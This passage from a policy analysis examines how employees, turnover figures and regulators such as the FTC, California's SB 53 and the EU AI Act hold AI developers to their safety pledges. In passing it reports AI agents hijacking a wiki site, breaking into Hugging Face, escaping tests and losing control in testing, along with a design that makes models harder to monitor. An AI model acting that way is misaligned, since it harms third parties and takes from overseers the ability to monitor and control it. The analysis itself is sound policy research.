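OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact with METR for that investigation. Wang managed safety programs. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations, but did not describe them (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

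Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a more detailed account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the committee the company created after the 2024 departures. They say that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had told him the problem was the way he communicated with METR. The letter says that the company was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it, and that he tried to follow the rules as they stood.

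Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and opened a sensitive message by accident because both inboxes appeared together. She told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep it possible to monitor models' reasoning. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed and believed that senior leaders supported the work.

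Outsiders cannot tell from public statements which account of Korbak's dismissal is right. Both could be partly true, since OpenAI could object to how he talked to METR without objecting to the fact that he did. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A developer that has promised to protect its models from theft needs to keep such details secret. However, the researchers volunteered specific facts that OpenAI could contradict, while OpenAI's accusations were too general to check.

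The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever side is right. Colleagues who do not know which rule the three broke may avoid outside evaluators altogether, and the letter says that former colleagues had already become afraid to speak. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. In the earlier example, if fear cut each insider's chance of speaking out from 2 to 1 percent, the highest supportable cost would fall from 6.9 to 6.3.

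The letter also cited Altman's public promise, made on 12 September, to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw it. In November the company announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, so the worst of what they feared did not happen. It is less clear whether staff now speak to those evaluators as freely as Korbak did.

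Legal protection affects who hears about a breach. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, wrote on X that California law generally protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to the press or to private organizations. An employee who uses only the protected channels may therefore alert a regulator while customers, investors and job candidates continue to trust the developer.

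Insiders do not always speak out, even when many of them could. Nolan notes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but the public found out only when independent researchers revealed it. Leaks can also harm the work of safety staff. Korbak and his co-authors deny giving The Information details of a design that makes models harder to monitor, and say its article on the design undermined their efforts to agree limits on such designs with other companies.

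### What turnover figures can show

The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of its staff for two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

These figures suggest that the departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 were unusual. A company that keeps 67 percent of its staff for two years loses about 18 percent a year, so a group of 30 would normally lose five or six people in a year. By Kokotajlo's estimate, OpenAI lost about 14 in less than a year. Some of them may have left because OpenAI broke its promise on compute, but others had lost confidence in its leaders after the board crisis or left after their team was disbanded.

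SignalFire's figures fit the idea that safety promises help a company keep its staff, but they do not record why anyone left. They also predate Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge, so they cannot show whether staff minded. Pay and growth could explain much of the difference, because a fast-growing company will keep more of its people even if they have stopped believing its promises. Suppose a researcher receives $1 million of shares that vest over four years. If the share price stays flat, leaving after one year means giving up $750,000. If the price has quadrupled by then, leaving means giving up $3 million.

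Moves by well-known researchers are just as hard to interpret. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment. His move may have been a reward for the safer company, but he said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and about six months later he left Anthropic for the startup Thinking Machines. When several researchers returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in January 2026, Fortune (2026) discussed new laboratories' difficulty securing chips and their lack of products and clear business plans.

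Even a head of safety can leave for ordinary business reasons. OpenAI's heads of safety and ethics and its former chief operating officer all announced in the same week of August 2026 that they were leaving. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the changes mainly to strategy before a share offering.

Companies' hiring records would provide a better test. Anthropic, for example, could compare how many candidates accepted its offers before and after it dropped its pause pledge, separating safety researchers from other staff. If breaking or withdrawing a pledge deters candidates, acceptances should fall most among those considering safety work, and fall more at Anthropic than at rival companies over the same months. The comparison would also need to account for changes in pay.

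For this test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the offer acceptance rate from 80 to 75 percent, a company would need to make about 1,090 offers in each period. A safety team makes far fewer than that, so researchers could detect only a much larger effect unless several companies pooled their records. Interviews with people who declined an offer might reveal more, particularly if an outside organization conducted them and the candidates had no reason to be polite.

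### Employees as witnesses

The four tests give different results for prospective, current and former employees.

| | Would they see a breach? | Would they mind? | What could they withdraw? | Do they act on current beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Rarely, unless friends tell them | Some would, especially in safety research | Their skills | Mostly |
| Current staff | Often, in their own area | Some would, but their shares pull the other way | Their work, at the price of unvested shares | Often not, since they can wait or bargain |
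| Former staff | Only breaches before they left, or those colleagues describe | Often, if they left over safety | Little besides their support | Partly, if they still own shares |

Job candidates are much closer than current staff to the short-run players that Fudenberg and Levine's theorem requires, because they choose between employers based on what they believe at the time. Current staff do not qualify, because they expect to stay for years, own part of the company and may accept a broken promise in return for a bigger team or a say in the next decision. Candidates, however, depend on other people for evidence and can be misled by a pledge that the company already plans to drop.

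Staff therefore seem to matter more as witnesses than as people who punish the developer by leaving. Kahn's sources gave the public evidence about a private compute budget, and Congress paid attention when insiders spoke. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members, quoted the 2024 warnings in a letter to Altman. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described the alarm that followed the warnings of September 2026.

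Employees give the most useful evidence when they describe a specific promise and what the company did instead, but these disclosures are also the most likely to break a confidentiality agreement. Developers could reduce this conflict by letting any employee speak privately to the evaluators now working inside the company, and by letting those evaluators publish what they confirm without naming the employee.

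## The legal record on regulators as enforcers of pledges

Employees who report a broken pledge often go to public officials, who can respond in two ways. Officials who stop trusting developers' promises can write stricter rules, which is a reputational penalty because it results from what officials now believe about developers. Officials can also punish the broken promise directly, under a law against misleading claims or one that requires companies to follow their published policies. This penalty is legal rather than reputational, so it can apply even if nobody thinks less of the developer.

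### Pledges as a way to forestall rules

A developer that fears regulation has a reason to make and keep safety pledges, because lawmakers may see no need for a law while companies seem to be managing a danger themselves.

Suppose a developer has pledged to use a safeguard that costs it 4 a round, made up of 1 for the safeguard itself and 3 in sales lost to rivals that do without it. Lawmakers leave the industry alone while the developer keeps its pledge. If it breaks the pledge, they may pass a strict law that would cost it 6 a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the pledge forever costs 40, while the law would cost 54 if it took effect in the next round. The developer therefore keeps its pledge only if it thinks a breach has at least a 74 percent chance of leading to the law.

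The threat fails completely if the law would only require every company to adopt the same safeguard. Rivals would lose their advantage, and the law would lower the developer's payoff by just 1 a round. The developer would do better to break its pledge and let the law pass than to keep the pledge while its rivals go without the safeguard.

Some developers seem to want common rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both support a comprehensive AI bill that Congress had not passed by mid-November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI originally opposed California's AI safety law, SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it asked the state to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This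 does not prove that the companies want strict rules, since they may support a bill to shape it or to avoid a harsher one. But lawmakers can hardly discipline a developer by threatening it with legislation it has asked for.

A new law also binds companies that kept their pledges, so a careful developer can suffer for a rival's breach, as careful chemical companies did after Bhopal.

### What has moved American officials

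There is little evidence that American officials have tightened rules because companies broke pledges. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The White House commitments were only three months old, so his order was very unlikely to be a response to poor compliance.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Eight of the state's representatives in Congress had intervened in the debate, according to Mission Local's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which was narrower and less strict. Gallagher writes that lawmakers could pass something only by working with the industry's existing approach, so they required companies to follow frameworks that the companies write themselves.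 The pledges probably made California's law milder.

Federal policy was moving towards lighter rules just as prominent pledges were failing. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge. Less than four weeks after the withdrawal, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

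Incidents had much more effect. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, describes several steps the Trump administration took to appear firm after unreleased models hacked websites. In October, the administration's AI task force told all developers to report incidents immediately and fix the causes. Curi presents this as a response to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems.

An incident is only a rough sign that a developer has broken a pledge. If officials react only to incidents, developers have good reason to prevent visible accidents but little reason to keep promises they can break without harming anyone.

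Elections can also weaken the incentive to keep promises, because a new government did not receive the earlier ones and may regard them as the other party's policy. President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office in January 2025, and his administration collected its own promises in the White House accord. Suppose officials are a developer's only audience, and there is an even chance that an election will soon bring in people who ignore its record. In the earlier example of a sudden rise in the cost of compliance, the highest one-off cost the developer would bear then falls from 8.5 to about 4.3.

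Officials may also judge a company by its politics, as Anthropic had warned its investors. Curi later reported that Anthropic was the only company whose executives the federal consumer agency confirmed it had called to testify, although unnamed people at other AI companies had also received demands. Anthropic also had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. If officials pursue a company for reasons unrelated to its pledges, keeping them protects the company less, just as false alarms weaken the incentive in the formal condition.

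### False safety claims as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC has often applied this standard to companies that broke their own privacy policies, which suggests it could also apply it to companies that break published safety pledges.

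Pledges that mainly protect the public fit this test less well than privacy policies do. The FTC presumes that a company's explicit claims matter to buyers, but a developer could try to show that its customers had never heard of its safety framework and would have bought the model anyway. Customers' indifference to the pledges, which makes them weak enforcers, would then also help the developer in court.

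The FTC could also have difficulty acting against a developer that sincerely promised to pause and later withdrew the promise openly, because the developer may never have made a false statement. The FTC would have a much stronger case against a developer that kept advertising a promise it had stopped keeping.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 without a fine, then agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. An order could therefore make a voluntary pledge binding, but only after the company had broken the pledge once.

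On 30 September 2026, a day after companies signed the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The investigation began during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls it the first major US regulatory action since reports of AI systems acting without authorization. The headline of *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) indicates that the investigation also covers the evaluator METR.

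The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. It requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies in subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to The Next Web's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over AI safety incidents* (2026). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

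Requesting both marketing materials and records of safeguards lets the FTC compare what a company told the public with what it did, as a deception case requires. But the known scope of the request is consumer protection in general, and none of the reports mentions a particular safety framework or a pledge to pause. A subpoena also does not mean that the agency has found a violation, only that it is gathering evidence.

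State officials have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June under its law against deceptive practices and other laws, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). It accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe (Associated Press, 2026). Eight more states sued on similar grounds on 14 October. The maximum total fine depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 100,000 users as a separate violation, Florida's maximum would be $1 billion.

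California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said OpenAI had "misled consumers and the public" and had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Barmann reports that the state wants damages and a court order to stop the risky conduct. ABC 10News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports an accusation of deceptive safety claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

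The suits by Florida and the eight other states concern harm to ChatGPT's own users, including children. California's suit also concerns harm to others, citing the break-in, which harmed another company, and possible attacks on hospitals and power grids. It relies partly on public nuisance law, which covers harm to the community and does not require a broken promise. If California wins on that ground alone, developers will have a reason to control their agents but not necessarily to keep their pledges.

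### California's duty to follow a framework

SB 53 deals with broken promises more directly. Since the start of 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing serious risks. A developer may revise its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change, much as the Seoul commitments allowed.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. A developer that saved more than $1 million by skipping a test would benefit even if the state always caught it, unless the state counted many violations or the developer lost something besides money.

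An official finding could have a larger effect than the fine, because it might settle disputes over wording like the one that followed GPT-5.3-Codex. In the earlier example, if a ruling raised the share of the audience accepting the strict reading from a tenth to a half, the highest supportable cost would rise from 0.9 to 4.5. The effect may be smaller for pledges that protect third parties, since British companies lost no measurable share value when regulators announced that the companies had harmed third parties.

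The law's duty to report incidents has already proved narrow. According to Mission Local, California said that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, the most notorious incident of the year, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

### The complaint about GPT-6 Astra

On 14 September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The evidence was simpler than in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that the law requires. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model and give it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

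OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards mentioned the tiers or had a section on any of the four categories. OpenAI did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project pointed out that this framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face break-in had drawn attention to.

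OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. OpenAI was therefore treating the newer document mainly as a guide to existing practice, but SB 53 requires the company to follow what it published.

OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers internally, which would help it if the framework promised only to assign them. However, SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of these risk assessments and their results when they release a new model, so private tiers would probably not be enough. The accusation looks stronger than the one in February because anybody can check a system card for a missing section. The company may still have a legal argument it has not made in public.

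No official finding on the complaint is publicly known. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and said it was monitoring AI companies' compliance with state law (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). But press accounts of the November suit give its legal grounds as public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, and do not mention SB 53. The older laws may suit the break-in better. Nearly a year after SB 53 took effect, developers still have no public example of the state punishing a company for ignoring its own framework.

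### Whether enforceable promises become weaker

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If a company must follow its framework but can choose what the framework says, it can protect itself by promising less.

Anthropic's conduct is the main evidence that this happens. The company endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of using its RSP to comply. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. As a result, Anthropic could be legally held to the new framework, which left it wide discretion, but not to the detailed RSP.

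An example shows why a developer might do this. Suppose a promise normally costs 1 to keep but has a 10 percent chance of costing 20, and being believed is worth 2. If the promise is voluntary, the developer can drop it when the cost jumps and accept a reputational penalty of 5. The expected cost is then 1.4, so the promise is worth making. If a large legal penalty would force the developer to keep the promise, the expected cost rises to 2.9, and the developer will not make it. Pause pledges are the most likely to disappear because their cost can jump in this way.

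The public loses less than it might seem when the voluntary promise disappears, because the developer would have dropped it anyway if keeping it became expensive. The public still loses the ordinary good conduct that the promise would have supported in the meantime, unless the company keeps a voluntary policy alongside the legal one, as Anthropic does.

Enforceability may not explain everything. Anthropic removed the pause pledge from the RSP itself, which SB 53 did not make binding. The reasons Karnofsky gave concerned competitors and the pressure on the company's risk assessments. A company may also want a short, stable legal document because it expects to revise its detailed policy often. OpenAI's legal framework added loss of control as a category, so it is not simply a weaker copy of the voluntary one.

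Gallagher also argues that a $1 million penalty does little to deter companies. If so, the fine alone is unlikely to have led Anthropic to promise less. Both of her arguments could hold if companies worry more about an official finding of a breach, a court order or the use of their own words in other lawsuits. The evidence from two developers with separate legal documents is suggestive, but a better test would compare what many companies promised before and after SB 53, including companies the law doesn't cover.

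An outside auditor would not solve the problem, because a company can pass an audit against an easy standard. Gallagher wants an independent body to write minimum standards, as an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator does for American accounting. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways to achieve them. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's flexibility is a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. This is a strong objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker one to a basic requirement that each risk tier have some safeguard.

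New York's RAISE Act will not change these incentives much, because it also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Under the terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European Union relies less on companies' voluntary promises. Its AI Act imposes duties on every provider of the most capable general-purpose models, and its code of practice offers a way to meet them. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market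 access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A company with annual revenue of $67 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter figure, could be fined up to about $2 billion.

The Commission has not yet shown how it will use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over agents that had escaped from tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the largest fines would not apply to some of the conduct that outsiders find hardest to see.

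### Why regulators are not short-run players

Regulators do better than customers on three of the four tests for an audience. They can compel documents and testimony, so they can find a hidden breach once they investigate, although it usually takes an incident, a watchdog or an employee to prompt an investigation. Many have a duty to protect people who never bought the product. They can also take away a company's money, market access and freedom to operate.

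Regulators do much worse on the requirement to act only on current beliefs, because they deal with the same companies for years and want things from them. California Attorney General Bonta's office spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plan to restructure. In October 2025 he announced that "extensive negotiations" had produced concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets, along with a commitment to stay in California, which had nothing to do with safety (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). A month earlier, he had said he was "encouraged" after talking to Altman about harm to children (Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). He sued the company the following year, so a regulator that bargains can still punish. But its response depends on more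 than whether the company broke a promise.

Federal officials are in a similar position. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC and also co-chairs the task force implementing the White House accord. Companies that cooperate with the task force may hope for gentler treatment from the FTC, whether or not he intends to offer it.

Bargaining can greatly reduce deterrence. Suppose a regulator could impose a penalty of 10 after a long court case, or settle at once for new safeguards that cost the developer 2. If the regulator values the safeguards more than a victory in court, it settles. A developer that expects a settlement will break its pledge if doing so saves it 3. Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee does not apply to an audience that bargains this way.

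Like Selten's chain store, a regulator also has a reputation to build. A case over OpenAI's missing risk tiers might cost California more than the few million dollars it could recover, but it would show other developers that the state checks whether companies follow their published frameworks. If the state lets clear violations pass while it negotiates over larger matters, developers will learn to expect leniency.
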